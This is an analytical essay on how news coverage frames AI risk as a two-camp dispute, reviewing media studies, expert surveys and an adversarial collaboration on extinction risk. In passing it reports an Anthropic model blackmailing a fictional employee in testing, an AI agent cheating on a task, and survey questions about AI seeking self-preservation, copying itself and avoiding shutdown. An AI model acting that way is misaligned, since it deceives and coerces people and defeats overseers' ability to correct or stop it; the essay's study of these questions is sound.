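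The German team also classified speakers by what they knew, and counted 730 as experts of some kind. Of these, about 41 percent were people who build AI, and about 25 percent offered moral judgments, including the novelist John Grisham, whom the papers quoted three times. Only about 20 percent had studied how the technology works, its effects or its limits, and these are the people best placed to tell a reporter how hard a system would be to control. The split is tentative because one person did the coding, and a second coder's agreement on expert type fell short of the usual standard.

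The mix of people quoted in German news coverage changed in April 2023, after the pause letter appeared in late March. AI developers rose to 35 percent of speakers and moral commentators to 18 percent, while ordinary users, who had dominated until then, fell to 15 percent. The researchers suspect that the letter caused this shift, which did not last.

Older coverage drew on a narrower circle of scientists. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of 30 years of US and UK news, in which the ten most-quoted AI scholars received 70 percent of the space given to AI scholars, and women made up 6 percent of the experts. They also cite a sample of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets, in which the reporter Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of the articles.

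All these counts sort speakers by profession, which reveals little about what they believe. Hinton and LeCun are both scientists, and Amodei and Andreessen both count as business, yet each pair disagrees about AI risk. A newspaper could quote equal numbers of scientists and executives and still present only one opinion about how soon powerful AI will come.

### Too much about extinction, or too little

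Critics have accused journalists and filmmakers of giving both too much and too little room to warnings of human extinction. The most recent dispute is over a documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in cinemas on March 27, 2026. In it, co-director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, asks experts whether AI will ruin his child's future.

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused the film *The AI Doc* of false balance in favour of the doomers in her Techdirt article *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*. She objected that the film presents Yudkowsky as an equal of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, opens with the worst predictions and leaves them unchallenged. For example, one interviewee tells Roher that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail a fictional employee on its own. Weiss-Blatt replied that the model did so only after researchers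 had put it under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts.

She also thought the film's middle position, which belongs to Tristan Harris, was not in the middle. Harris runs the Center for Humane Technology, which received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, for policy work and messaging among people worried about existential risk.

The blogger thezvi, in *Movie Review*, called the same film "a brilliant piece of work" and thought Roher had asked good questions of many of the right people. He and Weiss-Blatt disagree about the film mostly because they disagree about the danger. When she charges the film with false balance, she assumes that expert opinion goes against the doomers. Researchers can test that assumption by surveying experts, but not by counting articles.

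However, the film looks like the two-camp story with a middle added. According to Common Sense Media, which reviews films for parents, Roher moves from one group of experts to "a different group" with hopeful answers, then looks for a middle ground. Weiss-Blatt's list of the film's interviewees includes critics of present-day AI, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who fit neither group. She quotes another reviewer who complained that doomers and accelerationists both got too much time to describe extreme outcomes, making half the film resemble an advertisement for the technology.

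The counts give little support to the complaint that the news in general focuses too much on extinction. In the 27-country study, 7.2 percent of the articles that reported any harm mentioned existential risk. That is about 1,180 articles, or fewer than 3 percent of the 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers gathered. They concluded that newsrooms cared more about harms already happening than about the warnings of public figures. The sample ends in October 2024, so it cannot show whether coverage has changed since.

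The opposite complaint, which CNN carried in May 2023, is that the press treats a warning of extinction as just another headline. The counts fit this complaint better, since existential risk got slightly less attention than harmful chatbot content. But a count of articles gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page, so it is a poor measure of how seriously editors take a subject. It also can't show how much coverage is right. Existential risk's 7 percent of harm coverage is absurdly little to someone who thinks extinction has a one in ten chance of happening, and too much to someone who thinks the chance is zero. The doubling of vague threats after ChatGPT looks like a clearer fault than too much or too little coverage of extinction, because both of these readers would want to know what the danger is supposed to be.

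### Has anyone counted the sides?

The table shows whether six of these studies recorded the things that a test of the two-camp story needs.

| Study | Period | Number of sides | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | no | only past, present or future focus | no | mixed with war and security |
| Zai and colleagues | Nov. 2020 to Nov. 2022 | no, but for or against AI | no | no | part of the progress frame |
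| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 to May 2023 | no | no | no | a topic in the 400 sentences read by hand |
| Lüders and colleagues | Nov. 2022 to April 2024 | no | no | no | no |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Jan. 2022 to Oct. 2024 | no | no | no | spread over several categories |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Jan. 2022 to Oct. 2024 | no | no | no | its own category |

None of the six studies counted how many sides a report presents. They also didn't record how soon speakers expected powerful AI or how hard they thought it would be to make safe. Only the six-country study gave misuse its own category, which ranges from bioweapons to cheating on homework. So none of these studies tested the claim that AI news usually tells a two-camp story.

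Zai and colleagues came closest, because their coders recorded who was speaking and whether the statement was for or against AI. But Gebru and Yudkowsky would both count as against, although they disagree about much else. The coders put calls for regulation in a frame called public accountability, which wasn't divided into for and against. The dispute over speed and caution is largely about regulation, so this scheme would have missed most of it.

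Misalignment has a similar problem. The catalogue behind the six-country study has a subcategory for AI that pursues its own goals, but the published results merge it with software that doesn't work well, which is close to the opposite worry. The 27-country study merges misalignment with extinction, so a story about an AI agent that cheated on a task would have no obvious place.

### A coding scheme that would test the claim

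A better test would record what each speaker believes. It could work like this:

1. Collect daily news stories that report a disagreement about AI, and leave out opinion columns and guides to the factions.
2. List every person or organisation with standing in the story.
3. For each one, write down what the story reports about the four questions (timelines, alignment difficulty, main danger and slowing down). "Not stated" is an allowed answer, and coders may not guess.
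4. Count the sides. Two speakers are on the same side if the story groups them together or sets them against the same opponent.
5. Look up what each speaker had already said in public about the four questions, and fill in the answers a second time.

A story hides a crux if it puts two people on one side, their own statements show that they disagree about timelines, alignment difficulty or the main danger, and the story doesn't mention it. Here is an invented report to try it on:

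> Lawmakers clashed on Tuesday over a bill that would make AI companies test their largest models before release. Ruth Olsen, a computer scientist, told the committee that people could lose control of such systems. Priya Nair, of a patients' group, also backed the bill, saying that hospital software already misses sick people. Daniel Reyes, who runs a start-up, warned against slowing American companies down while rivals raced ahead. The committee votes next week.

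The next table gives what the report states. The invented earlier statements of the three speakers are in brackets.

| | Side | Powerful AI within ten years? | Hard to make safe? | Main danger | Slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen | for the bill | not stated (yes) | not stated (yes) | misalignment | not stated (yes) |
| Nair | for the bill | not stated (no) | not stated (no view) | faulty products | not stated (no) |
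| Reyes | against the bill | not stated (yes) | not stated (no) | not stated (misuse) | no |

The story presents two sides and doesn't give anyone's answer to the first two questions. It puts Olsen and Nair on the same side, although they disagree about when powerful AI will come, what the danger is and whether to slow down. Olsen and Reyes, whom it puts on opposite sides, agree about timing but disagree about whether AI is hard to make safe, a question the story never mentions.

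The omission could mislead a voter who supports the bill for Nair's reason. The bill covers only the largest models, so it probably would not apply to her hospital software, and the voter would get a law that does nothing about the problem.

The existing schemes would miss this. The conflict scale that Semetko and Valkenburg used on Dutch news would record only that there was a disagreement with at least two sides. The six-country study would probably classify both Olsen's worry and Nair's as system failures.

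A defender of the two-camp story could fairly answer that the news report is only five sentences long and that a committee vote does have two sides. Coders should therefore record each story's length and whether it is about a yes-or-no decision, and compare stories that are similar in both respects. They should also apply the coding scheme to a dispute unrelated to AI, such as one over nuclear power. Short news stories may leave out people's reasons whatever the subject, in which case AI coverage would be no worse than other coverage.

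The fourth step needs the most judgment, so two people should code every story independently. The fifth is the slowest because someone has to read what the speakers have published, which would probably limit the sample to a few hundred stories. The claim that two-camp coverage hides the real disagreement would be false if most people whom reporters put on the same side gave the same answers in their own statements, or if the stories usually reported how their answers differed.

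## What surveys of experts show about where they divide

Survey researchers ask every expert the same questions, so they can see which answers go together and whether they line up on one axis. Counts of news articles cannot show this.

### Tools and agents

The best evidence for two camps comes from a small survey in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Field asked 111 machine learning researchers, engineers and graduate students to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Respondents also chose when they thought people should build AGI, with options from never to as fast as possible.

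Field then calculated the correlation between pairs of answers. A correlation of 1 means two answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. Field drew each statement as a point and joined two points if their correlation was at least 0.25 and chance alone would produce one that strong less than one time in twenty.

The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

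The clusters also line up with how soon respondents want AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, and those who never wanted it gave 1.8. The belief that AGI is too far away to worry about, which 42 percent held, also correlated strongly with other answers. A reader who knows how soon one of these experts wants AGI can therefore guess their views on timelines and alignment difficulty better than chance, as the two-camp story requires.

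In Field's network, a correlation of 0.25 was enough to draw a line between two answers, though some links are stronger. Suppose two yes-or-no questions each split the experts evenly. If the answers were unrelated, half of the experts would give matching answers by chance. With a correlation of 0.25, 62.5 percent would, and the other 37.5 percent would still combine one camp's answer with the other camp's.

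Field's clusters are also groups of statements, not groups of people. The same network could appear if experts were spread along a single line from "tool" to "agent", with most of them near the middle. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed with a statement and half had strongly disagreed. The largest for any of the nine statements was 1.32, so the respondents did not gather at opposite ends of the scale, although they could still have formed two milder groups at "agree" and "disagree".

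The sample is also small. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 percent replied, perhaps disproportionately those who already cared about the subject. Safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the sample, which would be about ten people, and most of them came from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, which also paid for the survey. But the nine averages Field prints for safety researchers are all whole numbers divided by seven, so they probably come from only seven people. The survey's sharpest contrast is between these few people and everyone else. They averaged 1.29 on the off-switch statement, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry staff.

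Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Of the respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

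But experts may read about AI risk because they already worry about it. Field's own experiment gives little support to the literacy explanation. Each respondent read one of four short passages, among them a warning by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read, though a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field.

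### Experts who fit neither camp

On some questions in Field's survey, the answers did not split by cluster. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Industry staff disagreed with the second statement slightly more strongly than safety researchers did, though both groups were small.

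Yet 43 percent also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Since 43 and 77 add up to 120, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that publicists exaggerate a danger and that engineers should still take it seriously, but a reporter with only two labels can't accurately describe such a person.

A larger survey sorted people instead of statements, and it did not find two groups. Luye Bao and colleagues questioned 2,352 AI scientists and used latent profile analysis, a method that looks for sets of people with similar patterns of answers. They arrived at five, which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, summarise:

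- ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits: 40.9 percent
- ambiguous: 28.8 percent
- positive: 20.6 percent
- sceptical: 9.5 percent
- indifferent: 0.2 percent

The largest group of experts thinks both the risks and the benefits of AI are high, so it shares one view with the pessimists and one with the optimists. These are risks of every kind, so we can infer little from this result about how experts view the risk of extinction in particular.

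The 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, found a similar pattern on extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Sixty-eight percent thought that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would probably turn out well. But 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

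They also asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. The two-camp story is about this question, but the answers do not form two clusters. Five percent chose much slower progress, 30 percent somewhat slower, 27 percent the current speed, 23 percent somewhat faster and 16 percent much faster. Four in five chose the current speed or one step either side of it. Seventy percent also thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, so many of those who chose the current speed or faster must have wanted more safety work too.

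### Disagreement and doubt

A survey that records one answer per person can make experts look surer than they are. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, avoids this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel by asking for a range of possible outcomes on many questions. The panel began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers. The institute gives the same questions to superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and to a sample of the American public.

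*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, splits the variation in the experts' forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Suppose two experts predict the share of working hours that AI will assist in 2030. One expects 10 percent and the other 30 percent, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance (the standard deviation squared) within each forecast is 100. The two central guesses are each 10 points from their average of 20, so the variance between the experts is also 100. Half of the total variance therefore comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

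The real figures were almost the same as in this example. Experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49 percent of the variation, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51 percent. An article that quotes one confident expert on each side shows the disagreement but leaves out the uncertainty, which is about as large.

Murphy and colleagues also found that computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, with small differences that were rarely statistically significant. This is another reason to doubt that counting quoted speakers by profession shows which opinions reached the news.

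Individual experts disagreed widely, however. Asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of them gave more than an 81 percent chance and another quarter gave less than 30 percent. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the proof worked out with Claude, which prompted Alexandr Wang's post about a handover, came in November 2026, within about a year of the forecasts.

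### How soon

For its eighth wave of questions, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals on nearly all the non-physical work in every office-type occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert's best guess for the date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2039. Together, these answers imply a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050. The superforecasters' best guess was 2047.

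Among experts who answered both surveys, the share who thought AI would most likely rank by 2040 as a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38 percent to 53 percent in the nine months to spring. Even so, the experts may have underestimated how fast AI was improving. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey wave closed, the research group METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

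AI safety leaders expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey on risk and timelines. Half of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The survey's definition of AGI covered physical jobs as well as office work, which is a harder target than the panel's, so the gap between the two groups is wider than the difference in dates.

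This group looks like a camp on timelines, and also in its median estimate of the danger, a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. But individual answers ran from 5 to 95 percent, and people with shorter timelines were only slightly more pessimistic. The correlation was −0.25, as weak as the weakest links in Field's network. Even among people most guides would call "doomers", a person's timeline is a poor predictor of how dangerous they think AI is.

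They also disagreed about what to fear. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into the risk of people using AI to take over, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, which is a form of misuse. On average, they wanted slightly less effort put into the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 wanted more and those who expected it later wanted less.

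The choice of guests affected these results. Critics within the field objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from one circle of thinkers and had recommended essays on human takeover before the meeting. One organiser replied that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the essays. The survey also left out the question that matters most to the two-camp story, whether to slow down or pause, and one respondent complained that this should have been a separate option.

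### What faster progress would do

In the panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked about catastrophe under two assumptions. In the slow scenario AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period had died by its end, with AI as the cause. These are the median experts' answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

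| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They therefore agreed on much of what the two camps are supposed to dispute. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into adopting protective rules, a prediction about politics that someone can hold whatever they think of alignment.

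An expert may agree that developing AI quickly is risky and still oppose slowing down, because they think that cures for diseases are worth the extra risk or that a slowdown in one country would only let another take the lead.

Asking "what if?" also separates two disagreements that reporters usually treat as one. Suppose two experts both accept the last row of the table, leaving aside any scenario in between. One thinks rapid progress is 80 percent likely, so the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4 percent. The other thinks it is 10 percent likely and arrives at 2.8 percent. The first sounds three times as worried, but they agree about how dangerous powerful AI would be and disagree only about whether it is coming soon. Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on GDP growth use the same method to separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement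 about how it would affect the economy.

The institute also asked about smaller disasters, meaning an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the median member of the public at 35 percent. The experts were more worried than the public about such disasters, but more hopeful about AI in general. In the eighth wave, 57.5 percent of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public.

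Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Cyberattacks are usually misuse, but a power grid failure caused by trusting faulty software is neither misuse nor misalignment, and news stories about a clash between doomers and accelerationists seldom mention such failures.

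### Three percent and five percent

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Unlike the forecasting surveys, they asked for no numbers, and they sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6 percent, followed by inappropriate use (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent).

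The low figure for existential risk partly reflects how finely the team sorted the answers. Its 51 categories included separate ones for alignment and control (4 percent), advanced AI (2 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1 percent). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12 percent of answers. Combining the categories for bad, excessive or careless use also raises their total, to nearly a quarter. Existential risk and related fears still rank lower, but the gap shrinks from about seven to one to about two to one.

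The question also didn't measure how much more researchers feared one risk than another, so a researcher who fears misinformation most may fear extinction almost as much. Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes beyond the evidence, which shows only that few researchers put extinction first.

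Gizmodo's report on the AI Impacts survey gave the opposite impression, that leading scientists saw "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The two results are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could easily name misinformation, which is already here, as the biggest worry. A reader who saw only one of the headlines would conclude that AI researchers were frightened or that they weren't, depending on which headline it was.

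In the London survey, 51 percent of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than the sceptics, who doubted this, to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent against 1 percent). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though the worried and the hasty were not necessarily the same people. This makes the group hard to place on a single scale from speed to caution. The sceptics were the most likely to worry about hype (10 percent against 2 percent), and resemble Meredith Whittaker in the Fortune article.

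### How the wording moves the answers

Gizmodo's sentence also pairs the 5 percent with the wrong question. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of several versions of the extinction question. In one, respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median was 5 percent. In another, they estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause it, and the median was 10 percent. Gizmodo described the second version, leaving out the disempowerment, but gave the median from the first.

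The two medians cannot both be right. Losing control of AI is one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the danger easier to picture. Timelines depend on wording even more, as these answers from the 2023 survey show:

| What AI Impacts asked | Answer |
|---|---|
| When will machines do every *task* better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 |
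| When could machines do every *occupation* better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Every task: in how many years will the chance reach 50%? | 17 years |
| Every task: how likely is it within a given number of years? | 34 years to reach 50% |

The dates in the first two rows, 2047 and 2116, are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they point out that people who got the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. A reporter could quote the two dates as the views of two schools of thought, even though both come from the same pool of researchers.

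Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that AI would eventually be able to outdo people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took the survey and regretted it, because its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

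In *FAQ*, Grace defends the method by noting that the invitation did not mention risk, that 15 percent of those contacted took part, and that about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so it is unlikely that worried people dominated the responses. The 15 percent response rate is also higher than that of the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which Grace puts at 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses.

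This answers a complaint about who replied, but Dietterich objected mainly to the questions, and a leading question can sway even a perfectly representative sample. Grace accepts that framing affects the answers, and says it isn't clear what respondents had in mind when they gave odds for extremely bad outcomes.

A 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much framing can change people's estimates. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. Grace replies that this extreme result has appeared only once, and that people who have thought a lot about AI's effects give odds similar to or somewhat higher than those given by people who haven't. Both points are fair, but neither shows which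 format better reflects what people believe.

The institute has itself made mistakes with wording. Its first panel report put the average expert's chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 23 percent, but the question had asked what *share of the panel* would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explained why the two can differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. That expert should forecast a share of 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. Nobody knows how many respondents worked this out and how many gave their own odds of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

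The institute corrected the text. Its researchers said the mistake did not affect the report's main findings, and defended the question because they can check the forecasts in 2030, which they couldn't do with a private opinion. Titotal accepted this, but wanted them to ask the plain question as well.

Wording effects distort comparisons less when people answered the same version of a question. If a leading question raises everyone's estimates together, the most worried expert is still the most worried, and the links between answers to different questions may survive. Testing those links requires respondents who answered all the relevant questions, but AI Impacts gives most of its questions to only a random fraction of respondents to keep the survey short. Field's respondents did answer the same questions, but none of the nine statements required a choice between misuse and misalignment.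 Surveys also don't let experts question each other about why they differ. A group of forecasters and AI experts spent eight weeks doing that in 2023.

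## An eight-week attempt to find the source of disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who thought AI might well destroy humanity and eleven who thought it almost certainly wouldn't, and paid them to work out why they disagreed. In this method, called adversarial collaboration, opponents learn to state each other's views fairly, moderators keep the discussion civil, and the two sides try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

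The participants argued about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Matthews (2024), who covered the project for Vox, summed this up as "extinction or, at best, hell on earth".

### Who took part

The sceptics came from a larger tournament that the institute had run in 2022. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters traded arguments there for four months, with incentives to share their best ones, and that neither side changed the other's views much. Some readers blamed the format, suggesting that the superforecasters may never have heard the case for AI risk from anyone who could make it well.

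The new project was partly a test of that complaint. The institute chose eleven people from the tournament who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 percent and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. To find the concerned group, it asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, for recommendations, then searched more widely for safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

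The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone debated on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a call with someone from the other group in which each had to summarize the other's view.

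### Hardly anyone moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell slightly, so the group did not clearly move in either direction. One sceptic doubled a very low estimate only because most other people's estimates were higher.

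Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics were responsible for little of the change. Three said politicians and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had learned that *Homo sapiens*' record of wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected, one had come to think that AI might take over without killing everyone at once, and one gave no reason.

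Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the stalemate:

- The two groups had not engaged enough, or did not understand each other.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They had different worldviews, and AI was only one of the things they saw differently.

They found evidence against poor engagement as the source of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents wrote themselves. The researchers call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and three of the eleven concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

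A stalemate is also a common result. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had been through the process said whether it had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

### How to score a crux

To test the explanation about 2030, the participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it was yes. The researchers then calculated what chance of catastrophe each participant should give if the answer was no.

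They give this illustration. A concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. She finds a crux with a 20 percent chance of a yes, which would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent. A no would raise it to 29.7 percent. The numbers should average out to her present estimate, and they do:

0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 1.24 + 23.76 = 25.0

A forecaster should expect her possible upward and downward revisions to balance out on average. If they don't, she already expects to end up at a different forecast and should move to it now. One sceptic noticed this problem in their own forecast. The sceptic thought there was an even chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards, and so immediately raised it tenfold.

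The woman in the illustration has a 20 percent chance of dropping 18.8 points and an 80 percent chance of rising 4.7 points. Her expected net change is zero, but the average size of the move is 0.20 × 18.8 + 0.80 × 4.7, or about 7.5 points.

The researchers scored the crux using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A move from probability *p* to probability *q* scores *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). With natural logarithms, the drop to 6.2 percent scores 0.123 and the rise to 29.7 percent scores 0.006. The crux's score is the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each, which is 0.029. If she learned for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the score would be 0.562, so the crux scores about 5 percent as much.

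That score makes the crux look worse than it is, because the formula gives little credit for small shifts. An oracle would move her by 37.5 points on average, and the crux would move her a fifth as far. It was also a good crux by the project's standards. The single most informative question scored 5.3 percent of an oracle for the median member of the concerned group and 9.5 percent for the median sceptic.

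### The best crux closed a twentieth of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing their views closer, so the researchers also scored how much each question would narrow the gap between every possible pair of opponents. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, then known as ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table shows the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases the researchers gave them.

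| | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe, now | Catastrophe, if yes | Catastrophe, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two chances of a yes into one of about 22 percent. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than now. They reported a reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35 percent, apparently because they applied the percentage from their logarithmic measure to the gap in points. By either calculation, about 95 percent of the disagreement would remain.

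A yes answer would push Blake and Yael further apart. They converge on average only because both expect a no answer, which would make Yael less worried. This is different from two sides meeting in the middle once the facts are in.

### Different things would change their minds

The concerned group's most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. If that happened, the group's median estimate would fall from 25 to 6 percent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not have changed their estimates. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5 percent or more. Both groups trusted people like themselves, probably because they assumed such people would change their minds only for good reasons.

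The other leading cruxes also differed in kind between the two groups. The concerned wanted to know whether anyone would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, which would cut their median forecast to 2 percent and leave the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics were waiting for a demonstration, and wanted to know whether a technology capable of killing everyone was on the way and whether an AI would swing an election on its own initiative.

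Some subjects that get a lot of news coverage barely mattered to either side. The concerned group saw an 80 percent chance that the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them, and the sceptics saw a 10 percent chance. The median member of each group said this requirement would make no difference to the risk. The same was true of US economic growth above 4 percent a year.

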